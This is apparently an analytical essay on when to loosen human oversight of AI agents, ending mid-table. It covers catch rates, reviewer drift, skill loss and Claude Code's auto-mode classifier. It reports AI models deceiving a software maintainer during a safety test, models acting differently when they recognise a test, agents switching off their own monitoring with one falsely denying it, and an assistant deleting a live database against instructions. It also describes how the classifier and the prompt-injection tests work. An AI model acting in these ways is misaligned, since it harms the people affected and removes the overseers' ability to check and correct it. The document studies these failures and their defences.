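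Some safety records carry over to new settings. Waymo's June 2026 analysis included Atlanta for the first time, and the company's overall reduction in injury crashes remained 82 per cent (Waymo, 2026). But Atlanta's streets are more like those of Waymo's other cities than a freeway is. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. According to Understanding AI, a car trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026, according to Fortune, but the company continued to drive on city streets.

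A third problem is that copies of one system can all fail together. In April 2026 robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped across Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes appear to have followed. For a fault that affects every copy at once, the number of trials is closer to the number of days than to the number of miles. After 250 days without such a failure, the upper bound on its probability is 1.2 per cent a day, or about three such failures in the next 250 days. Running 10,000 copies instead of ten doesn't change that bound, but it increases the damage a failure would do.

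The hardest problem arises when a system behaves differently because it recognises a test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model attacked a real software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Its October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

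The newer models may have become safer, or they may have become better at spotting tests, and the lower attack rate alone doesn't show which. A thousand clean test runs would put an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on failures during tests, but no particular bound on failures during real work if the model could tell the difference. The model's own statements are not a substitute, since it could describe the attack as harmful and still carry it out. Records from real work are better evidence, particularly if a reviewer can stop a harmful action before it takes effect. But a model that knows a person is checking may behave well only until the check is removed.

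The incident does not show how often Mythos 5 would do this in ordinary use, because the institute had removed safeguards that customers would normally have.

### Reliability beyond the success rate

Suppose two payments agents each handle 90 per cent of invoices correctly. One fails on every invoice in a foreign currency and on no others. The other fails at random. The company can make the first agent safe by sending foreign invoices to a clerk, but it can do nothing similar for the second.

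Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, developed 12 measures to capture differences like this. They grouped them into four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost | Ran every task five times |
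| Robustness | Whether performance survives faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Injected tool errors, renamed fields and paraphrased each task |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | Had a language model examine the records |

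The score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because its behaviour is equally predictable in both cases, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The agent that fails only on foreign currencies scores 1 over all its invoices, while the one that fails on a random tenth scores 0.64.

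Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved only slightly on the research tasks and moderately in customer service. Agents often completed a task once, then failed it when given the same instructions again. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled technical faults well, but some did worse when the researchers only reworded the request.

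Other measures improved more. Recent models broke far fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Their calibration also improved: answers given with 80 per cent confidence were right closer to 80 per cent of the time. Discrimination, which is giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, improved in customer service but not noticeably on the research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse.

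A boundary that relies on the agent to ask for help needs more than calibrated confidence. An agent that reports 90 per cent confidence on every invoice, and is right on 90 per cent of them, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the company choose which invoices a clerk should see. Until an agent's confidence reliably distinguishes its correct answers from its mistakes on the company's own work, fixed checkpoints are safer than letting it decide when to escalate.

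Rabanser and colleagues used only two sets of tasks, with one software set-up for each, and a language model judged the safety violations. The newest models they tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, now have more capable successors. The results are good evidence that accuracy and reliability can improve at different speeds, but a company should repeat the measurements on the agent it plans to use. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements as autonomy grows, because an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when nobody checks its work.

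### Limits on damage reduce the evidence needed

One objection is that requiring this much evidence would block every useful system. Nobody could have driven 275 million test miles before launching a small taxi service, and people die in crashes during the wait. About 108 people a day died on American roads in 2024, by Scanlon and colleagues' count. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raises the possibility that releasing imperfect cars would help them improve sooner and save more lives overall, though it warns that public anger over a crash could also stop the industry.

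The best answer is that the amount of evidence should depend on how much damage the system can do. By the value formula, the clerk's check stops paying for itself when the error rate falls below about (c + f·M)/(d·L). Combining this with the rule of three gives the number of clean actions needed before dropping the check:

n ≈ 3·d·L/(c + f·M)

The evidence needed is proportional to L, the loss from one failure. In the payments example, the clerk catches 60 per cent of wrong payments and costs $7 per payment, including the cost of delaying correct ones.

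| Loss from one wrong payment | The check stops paying below an error rate of | Clean payments needed | Time at 500 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 in 86 | about 260 | About half a day |
| $10,000 | 1 in 860 | about 2,600 | About 5 working days |
| $100,000 | 1 in 8,600 | about 26,000 | About 10 weeks |
| $1 million | 1 in 86,000 | about 260,000 | About 2 years |

A company that limits each unapproved payment to $1,000 could therefore let the agent start almost immediately. It would also need a daily limit on the total, because 500 wrong payments of $1,000 in one day would cost half a million dollars. If the daily limit were $20,000, even an agent that got every payment wrong could lose only that much before somebody reviewed the day's work. The limit would still hold if an update made the agent worse, or if the agent had behaved well only during its trial.

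Software outside the agent has to enforce these limits. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. If the assistant had lacked permission to delete the database, the deletion would have failed whether or not it followed instructions. The limits need testing too, but checking that a bank rejects a $1,001 transfer is much easier than predicting everything an agent might do.

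A company can then raise the limits in stages. In testimony on driverless cars, RAND (2018) recommended regulation that gradually increases their use as they meet stricter safety criteria. Waymo's service expanded similarly, from Phoenix in 2020 to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. But clean payments of $1,000 are imperfect evidence about payments of $50,000, so the clerk should keep approving the larger ones until the agent has a record on those too.

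Planted cases can also shorten the wait. Suppose one request in 10,000 is a forgery, and the company wants fewer than one request in a million to end in a payment to a forger. Showing this with naturally occurring forgeries would take about 3 million requests. If the company instead plants 300 forgeries and the agent stops them all, the upper bound on the share it misses is 1 per cent of forgeries, or one request in a million. This works only if the planted forgeries resemble real ones and the agent can't tell them apart, and it doesn't protect against kinds of fraud that nobody thought to plant.

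Developers can't always limit the damage an action might cause. A taxi company can restrict its cars to slow streets, but a single crash can still kill someone. Developers then need other evidence, such as simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This gave Waymo useful evidence about fatal crashes without waiting for more to happen, but the evidence depends on how accurately the simulation represents the road. An AI laboratory considering whether to let a model train its successor unsupervised can't keep the possible damage low and has no past disasters to reconstruct.

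## How oversight weakens without a decision

A company can demand strong evidence before it loosens a check and still lose most of the check's value, because a written rule doesn't keep reviewers alert or skilled. For example, the rule that a clerk approves large invoices might stay the same for two years while the clerk's catch rate falls from 60 to 14 per cent. No manager would have agreed to that drop if asked. This drift can start with the reviewer, the organisation, or the agent.

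### Attention and rare errors

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the basic problem in industrial plants and other automated systems. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave a person to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Even a motivated person can't concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where little happens. Taking over also requires skills that deteriorate without use, such as bringing a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, where a novice would repeatedly overshoot. The operator may therefore be out of practice when the plant most needs a skilled person to take over.

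Automation complacency is easy to learn because careless reviewing usually gives the right result. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong. A clerk who approves everything unread makes the right decision 999 times out of 1,000, and a careful clerk does only slightly better with far more work. At 500 payments a day, a wrong one arrives about every other day, and the company may not discover it for weeks, so the careless clerk gets almost no sign that anything is wrong.

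Reviewers who are trying hard also miss rare things more often than common ones, a pattern psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for targets in a series of images. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of them did.

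People could miss more targets when targets are rare either because they get worse at telling targets from everything else or because they want more evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the second explanation. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence (g = −1.80), while their ability to distinguish targets barely changed (g = 0.13, not significant). Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ reliably from novices.

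This shift alone can greatly reduce a clerk's catch rate. Suppose bad payments look, on average, two standard deviations more suspicious to the clerk than good ones. A clerk who blocks everything above the midpoint between the two averages stops 84 per cent of bad payments and 16 per cent of good ones. If the clerk raises the threshold by one standard deviation, those shares fall to 50 and 2 per cent, even though the clerk can still tell good payments from bad as well as before.

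A higher threshold for blocking payments sometimes makes sense. If one payment in 1,000 is bad and costs $10,000, and wrongly blocking a good one costs $100, the lower threshold loses about $7 per payment and the higher one gains about $3, before counting the clerk's time. But if a bad payment costs $100,000, the lower threshold is worth about $21 more per payment than the higher one. A company that trusts a better agent with larger payments therefore has a problem if its clerks respond only to how rare mistakes have become and not to how large they are.

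Feedback can make the shift worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Software that notifies a clerk after each correct approval could have the same effect.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may indicate publication bias, and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible results. Searching an image is also simpler than judging an agent's work. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 per cent of trials, and instead attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. The same clerk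 could have both a high threshold and a wandering mind, but a manager can correct the threshold with better instructions, whereas a bored clerk needs shorter shifts or different work.

### Reviewers of AI-written code

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for drift among people who review code written by AI agents. It used public records from GitHub, where programmers propose changes to shared software and other people approve them, comment on them or request revisions. The 400 people in the sample had each reviewed at least ten changes by agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin, and together they completed 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

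Reviewers became more approving with experience. They approved 27.9 per cent of changes in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent, still less than half, in the latest tenth. The rise was smaller between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. Requests for revision fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. Individually, 52 per cent of reviewers became more approving and 28 per cent became less so.

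Reviewers also left 22 per cent fewer comments on particular lines of code, down from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). The median time between a proposal and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think the changes waited longer in a queue and that reviewers then spent less time reading them, but GitHub's records don't show reading time.

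To check whether reviewers had become more lenient with all code, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written changes to the same projects. In January 2025 reviewers approved 37.8 per cent of these and 30.7 per cent of the agents' changes. By June approval of human-written changes had fallen to 29.1 per cent, about 10 points below the rate for agents. The agents' changes had not become noticeably smaller, so it is unlikely that their approval rate rose because they were easier to review.

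A more plausible explanation is that the agents improved. All four main agents received updates during the period, and the study has no direct measure of the quality of their code. Yu and colleagues found that approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done but hardly at all with the date. This counts against the explanation, because better code should have raised approval among new and experienced reviewers alike. However, each reviewer gained experience as time passed, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, so the data can separate the effects of experience and date only roughly.

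The fall in comments doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers inspected agents' code less closely. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had rationally come to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected as closely as before. But reviewers often comment because they have found something wrong, so better code would also lead to fewer comments and more approvals. The study is good evidence that people came to treat agents' code differently from human code, but it can't establish whether they let more bad code through.

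### Skills that fade without practice

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They argue that because nobody can test every sequence of actions an agent might take, somebody has to judge its actions while it works. That person needs to know the task well, keep track of what the agent is doing and think critically about it. People maintain these abilities by doing the task themselves, which they no longer do once the agent takes it over. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Somebody who learns a job with an agent from the start may never acquire the skills.

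The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to overseeing agents, as they did to using search engines. It argues that a search engine returns pages for a user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan already under way. This is a good reason to expect overseeing agents to be harder, but it doesn't prove that people can't learn to do it.

The slogan also overstates the evidence. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on other people's research, much of it about people who use AI to do their work, such as writing essays. Somebody who spends all day looking for an agent's mistakes might get better at finding them. There is stronger evidence that people lose skills they stop practising than that overseeing itself causes the loss.

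The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced such a system but still did some colonoscopies without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4 per cent of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

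The study compared two periods without randomisation, so other changes could explain the drop. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that a clinician with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Allan Tucker, another AI professor, noted major changes to the endoscopy department midway through the study.

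Other doctors questioned whether the change was a loss. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, called it "skill reallocation". If the AI reliably spots growths, a doctor may concentrate on exposing more of the bowel lining or on deciding which growths matter. They considered this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong, so they recommended regular sessions with the AI switched off. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

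A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
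|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had the AI. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before it was introduced (95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). In Poland the ratio was 0.69. The Norwegian result therefore makes a lasting loss as large as Poland's unlikely, although the two studies counted different growths. It is weaker evidence about inexperienced doctors, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

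The studies also measured different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the deskilling effect may fade once the AI is gone. The Polish doctors may have developed a habit of waiting for the AI to point things out, which is easier to reverse than a lost skill. That would help a company that wants to take work back from an agent. It would help less with routine oversight, because a clerk who reviews an agent's work has the agent there every day, like the Polish doctors.

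### Choices that arrive already sorted

Even an alert and skilled reviewer depends on what the system presents. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader gives the example of a recruiter who reviews an AI-generated shortlist. If the system picks 10 people from 300 applicants and the recruiter hires one of them, the recruiter has rejected nine people and the system 290. The company's records will show that a person made the decision, but that person never saw most of the applicants.

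A system can also shape a choice by ranking the options, summarising the evidence or marking one option as the default. Bader adds that deadlines make the default attractive because challenging it takes work. Managers who have to justify departing from a recommendation, but not accepting one, will probably accept more of them. Bader's article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how often this happens.

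People who see an answer before forming their own also tend to lean towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view first. This won't always improve the result. In the *From Tool to Teammate* trial, where the AI was usually right, clinicians did no worse when it gave its opinion first. But anchoring is most dangerous when the AI is wrong, and reviewers are there to catch those errors.

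The way software presents work can change a human check even if the rule stays the same. Suppose a clerk who checks 500 payments a day catches 60 per cent of the wrong ones. An update to the payments software then sorts the payments into "routine" and "needs attention", and adds a button that approves all the routine ones together. The clerk still approves every payment, as the rule requires, but now reads only those that need attention. If that group contains 70 per cent of the wrong payments and the clerk still catches 60 per cent of those, the overall catch rate falls to 42 per cent. If the clerk uses the extra time to catch 90 per cent of those, it rises to 63 per cent. The company won't know whether the update helps or harms unless it measures the catch rate across both groups.

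Mitchell and colleagues describe how framing could get worse over time. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may use it in training. Tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training on those approvals would reward the agent for writing more such summaries, which would make careful review even harder. Each step is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present the full loop as a risk and don't report a case of it.

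### Organisations that get used to warning signs

Close attention does not always prevent drift. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in a joint of one booster rocket had failed on an unusually cold morning. Engineers had first found damage to these seals on a flight in 1981, although the design allowed for none. They analysed it, judged it acceptable and kept flying. When worse damage appeared later, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, so the increase seemed small.

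Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, people examined the seals, wrote reports and followed procedure, but their idea of normal damage gradually changed. This explanation doesn't depend on lazy engineers or managers who knowingly broke the rules. On the eve of the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer argued against flying in the cold, but they had to overcome years of documents that called the risk acceptable.

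All 24 earlier shuttle missions had returned safely, which seemed to support those documents. But by the rule of three, 24 safe flights are compatible with a failure rate of about one in eight.

Something similar could happen with the payments agent. It pays an invoice that is $3 higher than the order because of rounding, and the finance manager lets it pass. A few months later it pays one that is $40 higher because of freight, then one that is $300 higher because the supplier has raised its prices. Each exception has a reasonable explanation, but the company never decided to let the agent pay $300 more than the order. A reviewer would have noticed this by comparing each exception with the original rule instead of with the previous exception.

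Vaughan's case is also a limited guide because she studied an organisation that met with disaster, while many others accept small anomalies that turn out to be harmless. People inside an organisation may be unable to tell whether they are normalising a danger or learning that something is safe.

Workload can weaken a check even faster than changing standards can. If the volume grows from 500 to 2,000 payments a day and the company keeps the same four clerks, the time for each payment falls from almost four minutes to 58 seconds. Every payment still gets the required approval. The company decided to take on more suppliers, but probably didn't think of this as a decision about oversight.

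Competition adds to the pressure. Suppose two firms process invoices for other businesses, and one drops a human check that costs $7 per payment. Its customers notice the lower price immediately, but they can't see that its catch rate has fallen, and the first big loss may be years away. The other firm has to cut its own check or lose customers. Through each firm's deliberate choices, the industry loses its human checks without anyone having decided that it should. Customers, insurers or regulators could slow this by asking for measured catch rates, which would let the careful firm show what its higher price buys.

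### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and co-authors (2025) apply this reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people. Companies needed workers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, so people could push back by striking, emigrating or refusing to cooperate. If AI does this work more cheaply, institutions lose one of their reasons to serve people, and people lose much of their bargaining power.

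In this account, humans can lose influence without any AI system seizing power or anyone wanting that result. A company automates a department because its rivals have, and a ministry does so because the software makes fewer mistakes. The effects also reinforce one another. Companies with few employees could lobby for laws that favour automation, and a government that depends on their taxes would have reason to listen. The city council that gradually delegated its budget is a small version of the same problem. Kulveit and co-authors think the loss of human influence could become permanent and amount to an existential catastrophe.

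A serious objection to the argument is that if AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, they could warn citizens that they were losing influence and help them organise. But good advice doesn't remove competitive pressure. A shop owner may understand that automation is weakening workers' political influence and still have to match the prices of the automated shop next door.

Governments also probably don't serve only the people they need. Many spend heavily on pensioners, who mostly don't work but do vote. Norway's government receives large revenues from oil and still answers to its voters. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and pensioners won their benefits in societies that depended on mass labour. These examples suggest that strong institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, but they don't show whether those institutions would survive if hardly anybody's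 work were needed.

The argument also describes how the process could work without establishing how likely or how fast it is. That makes it a poor basis for a forecast, though it is still a good reason to track how much a society has delegated in total.

### Agents that weaken their own monitoring

An agent can also reduce oversight through its own actions. In October 2026 OpenAI reported two such incidents, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In one, an agent repairing software switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team. It had treated an earlier instruction about a different step as a reason to do so. In the other, an agent converting a program to a new form removed the program's connection to a monitoring system, then falsely told the user that it had not.

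Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, and both took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents pursued their tasks too single-mindedly, but that it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. The false denial is harder to call benign, whatever caused it. Two incidents are too few to show how common such behaviour is. OpenAI would need to compare them with the number of times agents could have weakened the monitoring but didn't.

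This kind of drift can go unnoticed because the figures look good. If an agent switches off alerts, the people who watch them see fewer and may conclude that the agent is behaving better. They might then relax further, even though the problem did not start with their attention or skill. OpenAI says it is making monitoring harder for its models to disable. A company can also keep the alerts on a system that the agent has no permission to change, and investigate if they unexpectedly stop.

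### Telling drift from justified learning

Reviewers may approve more of an agent's work because they have learned something true about the agent. If the agent has improved, the approval rate should rise. If reviewers have found that it never gets a certain kind of change wrong, they should spend less time checking those changes. A company that treated every rise in approvals as a failure would push reviewers to reject good work to look careful.

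The approval rate can't settle the question because it mixes the agent's error rate, the catch rate and the share of good actions that reviewers wrongly block. In the symbols of the value formula,

approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − d)

The table uses invented figures to show three ways the approval rate for an agent's code could rise from 76 to 83 per cent.

| | Bad changes (p) | Catch rate (d) | Good changes blocked (f) | Approval rate | Bad changes approved per 1,000 |
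|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 80% | 10% | 76% | 40 |
| The agent improves | 10% | 80% | 10% | 83% | 20 |
| Reviewers block less good code | 20% | 80% | 1.25% | 83% | 40 |
| Reviewers miss more bad code | 20% | 45% | 10% | 83% | 110 |

A manager who saw only the approval rate could not tell whether the number of bad changes getting through had halved or nearly tripled. The catch rate distinguishes drift from learning, and a company can track it by periodically planting errors of the same difficulty. If approvals rise and reviewers still catch as many of the planted errors, they have probably learned to trust the agent for good reasons, but if they catch fewer, the check has weakened.

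Planted errors suit this comparison better than real ones because their difficulty can stay the same. As an agent improves, it may stop making obvious mistakes and leave only subtle ones, so reviewers would catch a smaller share of real errors even if they were working as well as ever.

The share of good actions that reviewers block can then help identify the cause. At first, the clerk in the earlier example stopped 84 per cent of bad payments and 16 per cent of good ones.

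| What has changed | Bad payments stopped | Good payments blocked | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk wants more evidence before blocking a payment | 50% | 2% | Clearer instructions about when to block |
| The clerk approves half the payments unread | 42% | 8% | Fewer payments or shorter shifts |
| The clerk is half as good at telling bad payments from good | 69% | 31% | Practice or retraining |

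A lower catch rate does not always leave the company worse off. If the agent's error rate falls from 1 to 0.1 per cent while the catch rate falls from 60 to 50 per cent, the share of payments with uncaught errors drops from 0.4 to 0.05 per cent. The company might reasonably accept the lower catch rate, but it should do so knowingly, which requires having measured it.

A steady catch rate for planted errors is weaker evidence than a falling one, because planting errors also changes how people search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T that appeared in 10 per cent of displays. When the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with known targets among 250 ordinary ones and gave feedback on the extra ones, the students found more of the targets in the ordinary displays. In a second experiment with two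 kinds of target, students improved mainly at finding the kind that appeared more often in the extra displays.

At the payments company, planting forged letters could therefore make clerks better at spotting forged letters but no better at spotting duplicate invoices. The measured catch rate would look good while the clerks missed more of the other kinds of errors. The company can reduce this problem by varying the errors it plants.

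Where the company plants errors also affects what it tests. A forged letter added to the clerk's queue tests only the clerk. One sent through the ordinary post also tests whether the agent's sorting and summaries bring the forgery to the clerk's attention, and whether the alerts still work.

Nobody planted errors among the 11,429 code reviews that Yu and colleagues studied, so their data can't show how much of the rise in approvals was drift. The software projects could make a rough estimate by tracing later bugs back to the reviews where they were missed, although this would leave out bugs that nobody has found yet.

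## Permission prompts in coding agents: a boundary moved on evidence

Anthropic did plant errors before it moved a boundary for its own coding agent. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic then replaced most of these prompts with an automated check called auto mode. It published its reasons and much of its data, and outside researchers tested the check separately, so readers can follow the case from the first usage figures to the criticism.

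### From approving to interrupting

Many users had already moved the boundary themselves. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that automatic approval rose gradually over a user's first 750 sessions, from about 20 to over 40 per cent of sessions. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, with interruptions rising from 5 to about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping).

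Anthropic interpreted this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, but the study didn't measure whether interruptions stopped anything harmful. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions), and another 17 per cent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Some of the rise in automatic approval may also come from people changing a default they disliked.

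Claude provided some of the oversight itself by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic called such stops an important kind of oversight, though it acknowledged that Claude may not stop at the right moments. The company advised governments not to require human approval of every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

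### How auto mode decides

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described an alternative for people tired of clicking "approve". Until then, a user who wanted fewer prompts could confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that takes work to maintain, or switch off the permission checks altogether. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in the user's place. Claude Code handles each proposed action in a fixed order:

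1. It applies any rules the user or the organisation has written, which may allow the action, forbid it or require a prompt.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files inside the project without review, since users can inspect and undo those edits later.
3. It sends nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, to the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about the action before making a final decision. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4 per cent. However, on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, the share that got through rose from 6.6 per cent with the filter alone to 17 per cent with both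 stages.

Anthropic shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve a command, and it keeps out instructions that an attacker may have hidden in a web page or file the agent reads. But it also removes useful evidence. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job 4127, the classifier can't look up whose job that is.

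By default, the classifier blocks dozens of actions, including production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and force-pushing, which overwrites a project's shared history. Users can override some of these blocks by requesting the specific action. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does.

When Claude Code blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action, according to Anthropic's documentation. If the classifier fails to give a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

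The classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. However, the classifier can only block a leak it recognises, and the March version missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 synthetic attempts. An organisation that needs a firmer boundary can write a deny rule, which Claude Code applies before it consults the classifier.

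### The case for a new default

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode. The change took effect a week later, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*. Enterprise customers initially had to opt in.

Anthropic began by looking at how Claude Code's users responded to permission prompts. Users approved 97 per cent of requests to carry out a single action, but rejected 39 per cent of plans, in which Claude proposes a whole piece of work before starting it. The high approval rate proves little by itself, since most commands are harmless, but the contrast with plans shows that users are willing to refuse when they care about the decision.

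Many users had also disabled some or all of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed every shell command, and another 43 per cent had rules that were nearly as broad, such as allowing anything run through Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For those users, the practical alternative to auto mode was often to run commands with no check.

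In the main experiment, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent). Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

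Anthropic also reported how far the two overlapped. Auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. Another 110 got past both. Testers therefore caught about 5 per cent of what auto mode missed, and requiring their approval as well would have raised the overall catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic then looked for harm in real work. It had a model grade sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions.

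Two outside firms tested the system against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read, in 72 scenarios, trying each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks switched off, only 0.09 per cent succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so this result is mainly evidence that the models resist such attacks, not that auto mode stops them.

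### The catch rates in the value formula

To put these catch rates into the value formula, suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and causes an average loss of $1,000. A wrongly blocked command costs $1 in delay. A developer spends ten seconds, worth 25 cents, on each prompt, and the classifier costs one cent per command. These figures are invented, but the catch rates are Anthropic's. For wrong blocks, the table uses the classifier's March rate of 0.4 per cent and 3 per cent for people. People rejected 3 per cent of all prompts, so their rate of wrong blocks is at most about that.

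| Check | Catch rate | Value per command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester, average over the study | 13.6% | −14 cents |
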